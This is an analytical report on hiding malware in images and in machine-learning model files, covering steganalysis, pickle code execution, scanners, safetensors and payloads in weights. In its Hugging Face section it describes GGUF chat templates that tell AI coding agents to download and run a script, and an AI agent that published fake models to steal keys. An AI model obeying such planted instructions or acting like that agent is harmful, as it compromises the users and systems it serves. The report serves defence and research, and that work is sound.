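Most recent detectors are neural networks trained on pairs of pictures, one clean and one with a payload. The ALASKA challenge, a public competition, ranks detectors by how many carriers they miss when they wrongly flag 5% of clean pictures. Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas designed it around the constraints of a forensic analyst, with pictures from many sources (*The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge*). A 5% rate is useful for comparing detectors but far too high for screening a company's mail. If one picture in 100,000 were a carrier, at most one flag in 5,000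 would be correct.

Detection accuracy depends heavily on how much data the attacker hides and how carefully. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (Mallet, 2026) studied programs that hide a whole picture inside another of the same size. An established type of detector recognised the results with over 99% accuracy. Smaller payloads in well-chosen places are harder to find. *PENet+* (2026) cites a test on ALASKA pictures with a payload of 0.4 bits per colour value, in which an earlier version of its detector was right 80% of the time. Two competing detectors scored 76% and 50%, and the second score is no better than chance if half the pictures contained hidden data.

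*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on twelve hiding methods and two collections of pictures. It rated them by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pictures that really contain hidden data with the share of pictures containing hidden data that were flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. On ALASKA pictures, the best detector averaged 0.997 when the hidden data was a picture and 0.969 when it was text. It took about 1.4 milliseconds per picture, so computing time is no obstacle to screening.

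Those scores come from tests in which half the pictures were carriers. A detector that caught 99% of carriers and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pictures would do very well in such a test. If one picture in 100,000 were a carrier, only about one in 1,000 of the detector's flags would be correct.

The scores also fell sharply when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. Sun and colleagues found that one detector scored 0.99 on a hiding method when both sets came from the same collection, but 0.03 when the test pictures came from the other collection. When they kept the collection the same but changed the hiding method, the detector's score fell from 0.98 to 0.01, which means it missed almost every carrier.

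### Unfamiliar cameras and software

*Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) explains why unfamiliar pictures cause such failures. When a camera takes a photo, the random noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next. The camera or an editing program then processes the photo, and the noise in neighbouring pixels becomes correlated. Noise reduction makes neighbouring pixels more alike, and sharpening makes them differ more. A payload also changes the noise slightly, so a detector trained on images processed one way may mistake the effects of other processing for a payload, or miss a real payload. Researchers call this problem cover-source mismatch (CSM).

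Abecidan and colleagues measured the effect on photos that three Flickr users had taken with different cameras. They trained detectors on three sets of pictures: photos from the same user, unprocessed photos compressed with the same JPEG settings, and photos processed to imitate that user's. For the third set, they estimated the processing from 500 of the user's pictures. Half of these contained hidden data, but the researchers did not know which ones.

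| Camera | Error after training on the same user's photos | Error after matching only the JPEG settings | Error after imitating the processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 1% | 38% | 9% |
| Nikon | 3% | 33% | 10% |
| Canon | 1% | 46% | 27% |

Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the detector with matching JPEG settings was almost useless on the Canon photos. The payloads were large, at one bit per nonzero coefficient, and the detectors had been trained on the hiding method used. An attacker who used a smaller payload or an unknown method would be harder to catch.

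Imitating the processing removed much of the error, but the method needs several hundred pictures that all went through the same processing. A forensic examiner with a suspect's photo collection may have that many, but a mail filter receives pictures from thousands of phones and editing programs, often one at a time. Training on more varied pictures helps only partly. A detector trained on a mixture of eight sources had an error of 10% on the Nikon photos but 37% on the Canon ones.

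Chaganti and colleagues concluded in 2021 that detectors were not accurate enough for everyday use in companies. The 2026 tests give little reason to think this has changed for mail filters, although detectors have become very good at recognising familiar methods in familiar pictures.

### Cleaning every picture

Sanitising avoids false alarms because the defender treats every picture the same way. The simplest step is to strip the metadata, which leaves the picture itself unchanged. A more thorough program copies only the parts that a viewer needs into a new file. It can also re-encode the picture by decoding it to pixels and compressing them again.

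| Step | Payload in metadata | Appended payload | Payload in the lowest bits of pixels | Payload in JPEG coefficients | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping metadata | Removed | May remain | Remains | Remains | Date, location, copyright notice |
| Rebuilding the file without recompressing | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains | The same, and any attached video |
| Re-encoding as a JPEG with new settings | Removed if the program doesn't copy metadata | Removed | Almost always destroyed | Usually destroyed | Some fine detail, and any attached video |

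A payload can survive re-encoding. If a program opens a PNG and saves it as a PNG again, every pixel keeps its value and the payload survives. A JPEG payload can also survive if the program reuses the original compression settings. In the earlier example of JPEG compression, a viewer multiplied a stored coefficient of 15 by a step size of 16 to get 240. Dividing 240 by 16 gives 15 again, with the same last bit. Dividing it by a new step size of 13 gives about 18.46, which rounds to 18, so the last bit changes from 1 to 0. A sanitiser should therefore change the compression settings, or resize or crop the picture slightly so that the 8 × 8 blocks fall in different places.

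For a PNG, a defender can replace the last bit of every colour value with a random one. This changes each value by at most one level, which nobody can see, and destroys any payload stored only in those bits. (Defenders can clean model weights in a similar way.) An attacker could use higher bits instead, but changes to those are easier to see.

The loss of quality is small for most photos. In the row of greyscale pixels from the earlier JPEG example, no value changed by more than 5 levels out of 256. But the losses from repeated compression add up, and even small changes may be unacceptable in medical images or legal evidence. Any change to the file also invalidates a digital signature on it.

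Social media sites re-encode pictures to save space, which gives some idea of how well this works in practice. Sun and colleagues hid pictures inside other pictures using the best method in their comparison, uploaded ten to each of three sites, and then downloaded them. Facebook's compression made all ten hidden pictures unrecoverable. X and Instagram did not compress the uploads further, and the hidden pictures remained readable. Ten pictures per site is a small sample, and the sites may treat other file types or sizes differently.

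A hidden program is more fragile than a hidden picture, which may still be recognisable with some errors. If re-encoding flipped one bit in 1,000 at random, a 1,000-byte payload would contain eight wrong bits on average and have about a 0.03% chance of arriving intact. Attackers can add bits that let the loader correct errors, but these leave less room in the picture for the payload.

Attackers can also design a payload for a particular site. Sun and colleagues describe how an attacker could compare pictures before and after uploading, work out the site's compression settings, and train a hiding program on pictures compressed the same way. This partly restored the ability to recover the payload. They suggest that sites vary their compression at random so that attackers can't prepare for one fixed setting.

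A sanitiser can be attacked because it has to open every picture that strangers send. If its decoder has a bug like those in GDI+ or libwebp, an attacker could use a malicious picture to take over the machine running it. Defenders should run the sanitiser in a sandbox.

### Why the loader is often easier to catch

A loader has to be code, which security products already concentrate on. It also has to read a picture, extract data from it and run the result as a program. This combination is unusual, because programs that read pictures, such as photo editors, have no reason to run data from them. A rule that looks for it should raise far fewer false alarms than a test for slightly uneven pixel values. Koi Security found GhostPoster this way, when its software flagged an extension for reading the bytes of its own icon.

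Watching the loader also works regardless of where the payload is hidden. A detector that looks for payloads in JPEG coefficients may need to be trained on examples of the same hiding method and similar photos. A monitor that detects a script downloading a picture and then starting a program doesn't need those examples. In the attack that Stevens analysed, running the malware revealed which picture it used, so there was no need to search millions of others.

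Stopping one loader achieves much more than blocking one picture, because it can make many pictures useless to an attacker. The attacker can replace a blocked picture within seconds by putting the same payload in another. A sanitiser at the edge of a company's network cleans only the pictures that pass through it, and a loader may fetch its picture over an encrypted connection that the sanitiser can't read.

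Loaders also try to avoid detection. Stegoloader's loader quit if it found signs that a researcher was watching it, and GhostPoster and StegoAd waited for days before doing anything. A monitor has to keep checking a program after the user installs it, because a check at installation would miss this behaviour. Even then, it may detect the loader only after some of the attacker's code has run.

Sites that host pictures can't watch for loaders, because the loaders run on other people's computers. But when Stegoloader's operators put their PNG on an image-hosting site, the site could have disrupted the attack by converting the upload to a JPEG, even without knowing that the picture contained malware.

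## Model files that run code when loaded

Unlike most payloads in pictures, code in a file of model weights may need no separate loader, because some of the software that opens such files runs it, as Word ran macros. The likeness suggests an argument:

1. Some model formats let a file contain instructions.
2. Common software carries out those instructions when it loads the file.
3. People exchange such files freely and trust the source.
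4. So we should expect attacks like those on Word.

Attacks have followed, but they have been far smaller than the macro epidemics, and the leading software no longer runs most such instructions by default.

### How a pickle rebuilds a model

A program that trains a neural network holds it in memory as objects, such as tables of weights and descriptions of the layers that use them. To save the network, the program turns these objects into bytes from which another program can rebuild them. Python's built-in format for this is the pickle. A model file from PyTorch, the leading library for building neural networks, is normally a ZIP archive with a pickle inside.

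A pickle is a list of instructions. Python carries them out one at a time and keeps the results on a stack, a pile where each instruction adds or removes items at the top. To rebuild a table of weights, the instructions might be:

1. Find the function that builds tables, and put it on the stack.
2. Add the table's size and contents.
3. Call the function with these values, and leave the finished table on the stack.
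4. Stop, and return whatever is on top.

A pickle can rebuild almost any Python object because its instructions can call almost any function in the Python libraries on the computer. Some of those functions delete files or start other programs. If an attacker includes a call to one of them, Python runs it while loading the file, before the user runs the model. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

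Python is working as designed here. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, note that people have publicised the danger since 2011.

### Other models that come with code

Keras, another library for neural networks, lets model authors include a Lambda layer, a step in the network that runs their own Python function. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes these layers as a source of vulnerabilities in older Keras files. It considers SavedModel, the default format of Google's TensorFlow library, inherently more secure. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the security company JFrog ranks Keras models in both formats among the riskiest. Kellas and colleagues write that attackers could abuse some of SavedModel's operations, but that nobody has observed a real attack that did.

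Authors can also publish Python files alongside the weights. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain that a settings file can describe a network made of standard parts, but a new design may need code that no library contains yet. They found such code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million model repositories (folders that hold a model and its accompanying files) on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. That is only 1.74%, but nearly two-thirds of the models with such code generate text, the kind that has attracted the most attention.

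### What the software runs without asking

Until early 2025, PyTorch's standard loading function ran every instruction in a pickle file without prompting the user for confirmation, much as early versions of Word ran auto macros.

Hugging Face's transformers library runs a model's separate Python files only if the user's program sets an option called trust_remote_code. Attackers can get round this requirement as they got round "Enable Content" in Word, by publishing a model that doesn't work unless the option is set. The option may also do more harm than a single click, because it stays in the user's program, which may fetch a newer version of the author's code the next time it runs. Siddiq and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a respected author's account and changes the code there. Users can avoid running the changed code by specifying the exact version they have checked.

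The consent rule has also failed because of bugs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in another Hugging Face library that let a repository run code despite the safeguard. Word's macro check had a similar flaw in 2001.

### Whom people trust

Repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, according to Kellas and colleagues. About 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered the model in a safer format, so many users may never have loaded the pickle.

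Unlike Word documents, which mostly came from colleagues, models mostly come from strangers, so users judge a model by its popularity and its publisher's name, and attackers fake both. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated OpenAI and installed malware that stole data. The repository showed 244,000 downloads, but Claw Times reports that the attackers may have inflated this number and that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository seemed to be fake.

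Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes fake copies of the language model Qwen2 on Hugging Face that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular copies contained no neural network. Some criminals use Hugging Face only for advertising, which doesn't involve model files. The Hacker News (2026), in *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware*, counted 3,501 pages there that promoted fake game cheats.

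### Attacks and researchers' tests

In early 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. Most were PyTorch files, and Keras files were the next most common. But most of the "malicious" uploads JFrog saw came from researchers trying to show that they could run code, for example by opening the calculator. According to Kowatek's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, JFrog considered only 10 of the 100 "truly malicious".

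Even the model that JFrog described in most detail may have been a test. Loading it gave a remote server control of the computer, but the server's address belonged to a South Korean research network. The page for a nearly identical model told people not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy computer to the server and received no commands before the connection ended a day later. However, users reported harm from a third model by the same publisher, and Hugging Face blocked it.

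Other surveys also found few malicious models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one survey that found 91 malicious models in about 760,000, or about one in 8,400, and another that found 14 in 12,793, or about one in 900. Some of these labels can be wrong. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, ran in isolation a supposedly malicious model from an earlier collection and found it harmless.

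In January 2025, ReversingLabs, another security company, found two models whose pickles also gave an outsider control of the computer. It called the technique nullifAI. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe, and the site removed both within 24 hours of the report. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like proofs of concept. Their makers had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, so most users would only have seen an error.

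Two cases from November 2026 were clearly attacks, and neither relied on a pickle running by default. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings on an AI agent that published fake models to steal passwords and keys from servers. The first model had malicious code both in separate Python files and in pickles. PyTorch's current default settings block the pickles, so the attack depended mainly on users who allowed custom code. The agent tested the model on its own machine and so published its own keys. Five hours later it published a model that contained only code and no weights, which triggered no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no victims.

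In the other case, the attackers used GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Common software confines this program so that it can't reach the rest of the computer, but it can still add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two publishers:

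- Two models had a remote-control program appended after the weights. On 26 November, the publisher changed their templates so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run, which would extract the program and start it.
- Three models had templates that told AI coding agents to download and run a script.

The appended program did nothing until somebody ran the command, so the attack relied on the user to start it, as in ClickFix. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of these to the two models with the appended program, and says copies downloaded before 26 November lack the template that triggers it. Most of the "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title were therefore probably never infected.

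### Scanning by the hosting site

Hugging Face allows pickle files but scans them and labels the results. People can still download files marked "unsafe". Its main tool, PickleScan, looks for functions that an attacker might use. The site also uses general antivirus products, and in 2025 it added JFrog's scanner.

PickleScan and Python handled the nullifAI models differently, much as early antivirus scanners and Word handled documents differently. The models' pickles were broken partway through. PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python executes each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the malicious instructions before reaching the broken part. Hugging Face then changed PickleScan to handle broken pickles.

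Harmless models also use some of the functions that attackers use. Qin and colleagues examined all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in a sample of popular repositories, and every one was benign. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model that uses a suspicious-looking function to rebuild itself. They then tested three scanners on 715 files, of which 706 were benign:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Benign files it wrongly flagged, of those scanned |
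|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These files were atypical because Hugging Face had either failed to scan the benign ones or labelled them unsafe. Error rates may be lower for ordinary models.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, avoids the mismatch by letting PyTorch or another library find the pickle as usual, then intercepting the instructions before Python runs them. It uses a language model to judge whether the pickle uses each suspicious function in a way that fits with rebuilding a model. In tests, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of benign ones.

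Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories they studied. DITTO would wrongly flag about 67 of them at that rate, and PickleScan about 2,400 at the rate in the table. If one file in 8,400 were malicious, only about one of the 9,544 would be a real attack. An analyst could check 67 files by hand, but users who see thousands of false warnings will learn to ignore them.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

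PyTorch's restricted loader reads the same pickles but calls a function only if it is on a list of functions that ordinary models need. The loader became an option in November 2022 and the default in version 2.6, which was publicly released in January 2025, though Kellas and colleagues date it to November 2024.

Office's 2022 macro block depends on a label that files can lose, whereas PyTorch's restricted loader treats files the same wherever they came from. It also loads most legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model the loader would refuse. These exceptions matter because the 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

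Some software makers respond to such exceptions by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, disables the restricted loader in its own code because its models need functions the loader does not allow. Flair users can therefore lose the protection without changing a setting or seeing a prompt.

Kellas and colleagues propose a separate list of permitted functions for each library, which their program PickleBall derives from the library's source code. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 benign ones. The 51 benign models it refused, 36 of which were versions of YOLO, are still too many for a default setting. A list of permitted functions is also not a complete defence, since Pradhan and colleagues report an attack that got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

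### A format that holds only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file describes each table of weights and then lists the numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function. According to Düzgün, the loader also rejects files with bytes left over, so nobody could append a program as in the GGUF case. A bug in the loader could still let a crafted file run code, as a bug in an image viewer can, but Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure after independent audits.

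Users lose little by switching from pickle to safetensors. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) found that safetensors files loaded 1.24 to 1.87 times as fast as pickle files for all 11 models tested. Pickle was faster only for saving files of about a gigabyte or more, which matters to people who train large models and save them often.

Converting a pickle to safetensors sanitises it by removing the instructions and, unlike re-encoding a photo, needn't change the content the owner wants. Hugging Face has a tool that converts models and offers the result to their authors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that this tool made many of the conversions, although most model authors ignored its offers. Authors who convert a model often leave the old pickle beside the new file.

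Pickles are now much less common in new models. In March 2025, 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained one. Qin and colleagues found pickles in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure includes old repositories and the later one only new ones, so the difference between them doesn't measure a one-year decline. Many old pickles are still in use, and companies including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM have published new ones.

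Safetensors does not protect against Python files published beside the weights. Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners of the kind Hugging Face uses on repositories with custom code, and they reported nothing in the code that runs on loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly examine model files. A search for known malware patterns matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D drawing format.

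### Why no model file has spread like Concept

None of these reports, the latest from December 2026, describes a model file that spreads by copying itself into other models. Office workers edited and passed on the documents that carried Concept, but most people who download a model only run it. Those who train it further and save the result normally write a new file from the objects in memory, which don't include the old pickle's malicious instructions. A virus would have to interfere with saving, as Concept did, and would then spread only if the user published the new model.

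Most people also get their models from a few large sites. Hugging Face can remove a malicious model for all future users, as it did within a day in the nullifAI case, whereas nobody could recall the documents that Concept had infected. Removal doesn't help people who already have a copy.

Attackers can also upload as many fake models as they like, so the closer precedent is post-2014 macro malware, which did not copy itself either.

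Defences also came much sooner for models than for Word:

| | Word documents | Model files |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning or demonstration | 1994 | 2011 |
| First widely reported cases | 1995 | 2024 |
| Main format without code | 2007 | 2022 |
| Restriction by default | 1999 to 2007 for unsigned macros; from 2022 for files from the internet | Early 2025 |

Word's main macro-free format came out 12 years after Concept, while safetensors came out more than a year before JFrog's report. Word users in 1995 could already save documents in Rich Text Format, which has no macros, but it was not the default. Models were also easier to move to a safer format. Weights are only numbers, and the user's own library can supply the standard parts that make up most networks, whereas an office that gave up macros lost the tasks they automated.

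Relying on a few large sites is also risky, because an intruder who changed popular models there could reach many users without a virus. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code inside Hugging Face's systems during an attack by an autonomous AI agent. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) reports no evidence that the attack altered any public models.

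## Data hidden in model weights

An attacker could also hide a payload in the weights themselves, much as Stegoloader's makers hid code in the pixels of a PNG. The comparison between weights and pixels rests on four premises:

1. Files store weights, like colour values, more precisely than necessary.
2. Models are large, and people share them widely.
3. Scanners don't read the numbers.
4. A loader still has to extract the payload and run it.

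Experiments largely support all four for stored data. The comparison with macros and images does not hold for a backdoor that an attacker trains into a model, because such a backdoor needs no loader.

### Sign, exponent and fraction

A typical weight is a small number such as 0.02. Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, explain how the standard 32-bit format divides it. One bit gives the sign, 8 bits give the exponent, which sets the rough size, and 23 bits give the fraction, which sets the exact value:

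value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The number 0.02 equals 2⁻⁶ × 1.28, so its sign is 0, its stored exponent is 121 and its fraction is 0.28. Flipping the highest exponent bit would turn 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶, while flipping the lowest fraction bit would change it by only about 0.000000002.

A network adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so tiny errors in them hardly matter, but large ones do. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) found in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* that flipping a handful of sign bits can ruin a network. An attacker who wants the model to keep working will therefore prefer to hide data in the low fraction bits.

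### How much fits in the weights

Overwriting one low-order bit in each of a billion weights can hide 125 megabytes of data in a model. A 1200 × 800 picture can hide 0.36 megabytes at one bit per colour value. Overwriting bits doesn't change the size of the model file.

Language models usually come in 16-bit formats, and people often shrink them to 4 bits to run them on their own computers. Shorter formats leave less room:

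| Format | Fraction bits | Effect of flipping the lowest bit | Size of a billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | Up to 0.00001% of the weight | 4 GB |
| 16-bit (float16) | 10 | Up to 0.1% | 2 GB |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 7 | Up to 0.8% | 2 GB |
| 4-bit | None or one | Moves the weight to another of only 16 levels | About 0.5 GB |

An attacker could still put 125 megabytes into a billion 4-bit weights, but would have to overwrite a quarter of the model's bits, and every bit in the model is important.

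In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023), Agrawal, Jou and colleagues measured how much data can be hidden in a model's weights. They trained ten kinds of model to sort 15,356 malware samples into ten families, then overwrote more and more low bits of every weight until accuracy fell. In every model, they could overwrite most of each weight before that happened. The total capacity ranged from 7.04 kilobytes in the simplest model to 44.74 megabytes in the image-recognition network InceptionV3.

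*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) reports a range of 19 to 27 of each weight's 32 bits in those tests. The upper figure covers the whole fraction and four bits of the exponent. Sorting files into ten groups is fairly easy, so a language model might tolerate fewer altered bits. But a related study, *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023), concludes that any model that stores its weights with many bits is likely to have a lot of room for hidden data.

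*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* uses the same spare precision to make models smaller. Shrinking a model to save memory also removes much of the space where an attacker could hide data.

### StegoNet, EvilModel and MaleficNet

*NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) traces the idea of hiding data in model weights to 2017 research that used them to smuggle out stolen data rather than to deliver malware. *(A)iSpy* (2026) also uses weights this way, hiding a victim's training recipe in them much as Duqu hid stolen data in JPEGs.

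StegoNet, published in 2020, hid malware in a neural network's weights. One method overwrote the weights' low bits, and another overwrote whole weights and retrained the rest of the network to compensate. Two other methods used weights that already matched the payload, but the loader then needed a long list of their positions.

Small networks could hold little hidden data without losing much accuracy. StegoNet reports that overwriting low bits with a 12.8-megabyte payload lowered the accuracy of one large image-recognition network from 78.0% to 77.3%. With the same method, a 372-kilobyte payload lowered the accuracy of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 70.9% to 0.2%.

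Wang, Liu and Cui (2021), in *EvilModel*, hid more data by replacing the weights of whole neurons, the units that make up a layer. They overwrote three of the four bytes in each weight and chose the remaining byte so that the number stayed small. They used a 178-megabyte network that sorted greyscale pictures into ten classes. It could hold 26.8 megabytes of malware with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. When they retrained the rest of the network around the payload, it could hold 36.9 megabytes, about a fifth of the file, with the same loss.

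This case favoured the attacker, because a network that large has many neurons that contribute little to sorting pictures into ten classes. Hiding 3.4 megabytes of malware in a 13.55-megabyte MobileNet cut its accuracy from 71.9% to 39.7%.

Small changes to the weights ruin these payloads as easily as small changes to pixels ruin payloads hidden in images. Researchers designed MaleficNet, first published in 2022, to survive such changes. *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024) describes its second version, which spreads each bit of the payload as a faint pattern over many weights. The loader adds up the traces of the pattern, so random changes to single weights mostly cancel out, and an error-correcting code repairs many of the remaining errors. The method can store megabytes of malware and also works with 16-bit weights.

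### Hiding data in the order of neurons

The neurons in a hidden layer of a language model can swap places without changing what the model computes, as long as their connections move with them. In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) use the order of the neurons to store data, a hiding place with no real equivalent in a picture.

Data can be stored in the order of a model's neurons. Five neurons have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, enough to represent any of the 64 possible 6-bit messages. In general, the order of *n* neurons can store log₂(*n*!) bits, rounded down. Each of the 32 layers of the language model Mistral 7B has a block of 14,336 neurons that can be reordered, which gives about 22 kilobytes per layer.

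By this calculation, Mistral 7B can hold 714 kilobytes in total and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B can hold 16.7 megabytes. Wood and Stringer tested the figure for Mistral by storing an animated picture of 703,718 bytes, padded to fill the capacity, and recovered it perfectly. They read it from a safetensors file, which shows that a payload can be hidden even in a format that cannot contain code.

One low bit in each of Mistral's roughly seven billion weights would hold more than a thousand times as much data as reordering the weights. But reordering doesn't change any weight's value, so a test for altered values would not detect it.

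### Can a defender find the payload?

In the EvilModel experiment, Wang and colleagues uploaded some of their infected models to VirusTotal, where none of 58 antivirus engines flagged them. Each of eight malware samples from the same study had triggered alarms from at least 32 engines before the researchers hid it. In 2026, Wood and Stringer still knew of no general-purpose scanner that could extract a payload from the order of the weights.

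Statistical tests detect hidden data only when the attacker overwrites many bits of each weight. Gilkarov and Dubin overwrote between 1 and 23 low bits of every weight in collections of small image classifiers, then trained detectors to tell the altered models from clean ones. When the payload filled all 23 fraction bits, one type of detector was right 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the collection. At 20 bits or fewer, it did about as well as guessing. Detectors that examined the weights directly did well down to 18 bits. An attacker who used 17 bits per weight could store more than two gigabytes in a billion weights.

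A payload in the low bits of a model's weights is hard to detect because training leaves those bits looking almost random, and an encrypted payload looks random too. In a photo, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a detector can compare them. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry*, note that the usual distribution of weights is harder to describe than that of conventional carriers. However, a payload would be obvious in the extra fraction bits of a model converted from 16 to 32 bits, because those bits should all be zero.

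Researchers disagree about whether anyone can detect MaleficNet. Hitaj and colleagues say that it escapes statistical analysis even when the defender knows how it works. Gilkarov and Dubin developed detectors that need few training examples in *Model X-Ray* (2024), and later wrote in *NeuPerm* that these detectors generalise well to MaleficNet. But Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no public method could detect such payloads. Because nearly all models are clean, even a detector with a low false-positive rate could flag more clean models than infected ones.

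A defender with a trusted copy of the model can compare it with the suspect file. An attacker can avoid detection by presenting the infected model as a new version with extra training, so that people expect its weights to differ. For payloads stored in the order of neurons, Wood and Stringer show that an attacker with a secret key can make the order look completely random. They conclude that defenders should clean every untrusted model instead of trying to detect payloads.

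### Cleaning the weights

Low-bit payloads are easy to destroy, because a defender can randomise the low bits of weights just as in a PNG. *(A)iSpy* found low-bit payloads highly sensitive to any change, while data spread over groups of 1,024 weights was more robust. MaleficNet is therefore a harder test for a cleaning method:

| Cleaning step | Low-bit payload | MaleficNet payload | Measured effect on a model | Source for the effect |
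|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding small random noise (standard deviation 0.0001) | Destroyed | Survived | Accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 80.84% to 80.82% | Gilkarov and Dubin |
| Adding strong noise (standard deviation 0.1) | Destroyed | Destroyed | Accuracy of ResNet50 fell to 0.1% | Gilkarov and Dubin |
| Training for 50 more rounds | Destroyed in the layers that change | Destroyed in 1 of 5 networks | Networks kept 99–100% of their accuracy | Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues |
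| Setting 75% of weights to zero | Usually destroyed | Destroyed in 3 of 5 networks | Those three kept 76–79% of their accuracy | Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Destroyed | Probably destroyed, but little tested | Mistral 7B's most likely next word stayed the same 98.4% of the time | Wood and Stringer |
| Reshuffling neurons | Destroyed | Destroyed | Mistral 7B's most likely next word stayed the same at least 98.6% of the time | Wood and Stringer |

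Further training does not reliably destroy even simple payloads, because people often train only part of a model. Wang and colleagues froze the layer that held their malware, retrained the others, and recovered every payload intact.

The studies' results also differ on how much accuracy a network loses when some of its weights are set to zero, a step called pruning. Gilkarov and Dubin report that pruning 1% of ResNet50's weights cut its accuracy from 81% to 55%. When Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues pruned half the weights of a network of the same design, it lost only 1% of its accuracy. The second network had an easier task, sorting pictures into ten classes instead of a thousand, but that hardly explains so large a gap. The two teams may have chosen which weights to remove in different ways.

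Reshuffling neurons works because MaleficNet's loader reads each part of the pattern from a particular place. Gilkarov and Dubin hid nine real malware samples, one at a time, in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. The loader can recover a payload only if the payload's signal is at least as strong as the surrounding noise, a ratio of 1. Reshuffling reduced that ratio from about 7 to below zero for every sample, and changed the model's score on a reading test only from 18.09 to 18.01.

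That method reached only about 60% of the model's weights. When Wood and Stringer tried it on another small language model, payloads in the table that represents words always survived, because the method didn't change that table. Their own version moves every weight and removed the payload in every test. Weights are easier to clean than pictures in this respect, because shuffling a photo's pixels changes the photo.

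Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around reshuffling by sorting the weights into a standard order before hiding the payload, and having the loader sort them again before reading it. Cleaning must also happen before any loader runs. If the loader is in a pickle file, a user who opens the file in the normal way and then cleans the weights may be too late.

### The loader, and the absence of known attacks

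The weights of every model described so far do nothing by themselves. EvilModel assumes that a receiving program is already on the victim's computer. MaleficNet's demonstration needed no separate program only because the model file contained loading code that common machine-learning software ran by default. PyTorch's restricted loading is meant to block such code, and safetensors files have no place for it. An attacker could still put the loader in a Python package that users install with the model. Wood and Stringer note that such a loader would consist mostly of ordinary operations on tables of numbers, so it might not look suspicious.

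No report published by early December 2026 documents a real attack that hid malware in the values or order of weights. Wood and Stringer wrote in September that attackers typically hide payloads in code and data separate from the weights. In the GGUF attack two months later, the program came after the weights in the file, much as ZeusVM crudely placed its list of banks after the image data in a picture of a sunset.

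Attackers have had little reason to use anything subtler. A loader that can reach the internet can download its payload, so hiding the payload in the weights would help most on a computer cut off from outside networks. But the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that none exist, since few people check weights for hidden data and the available tests miss careful attempts.

### Backdoors that need no loader

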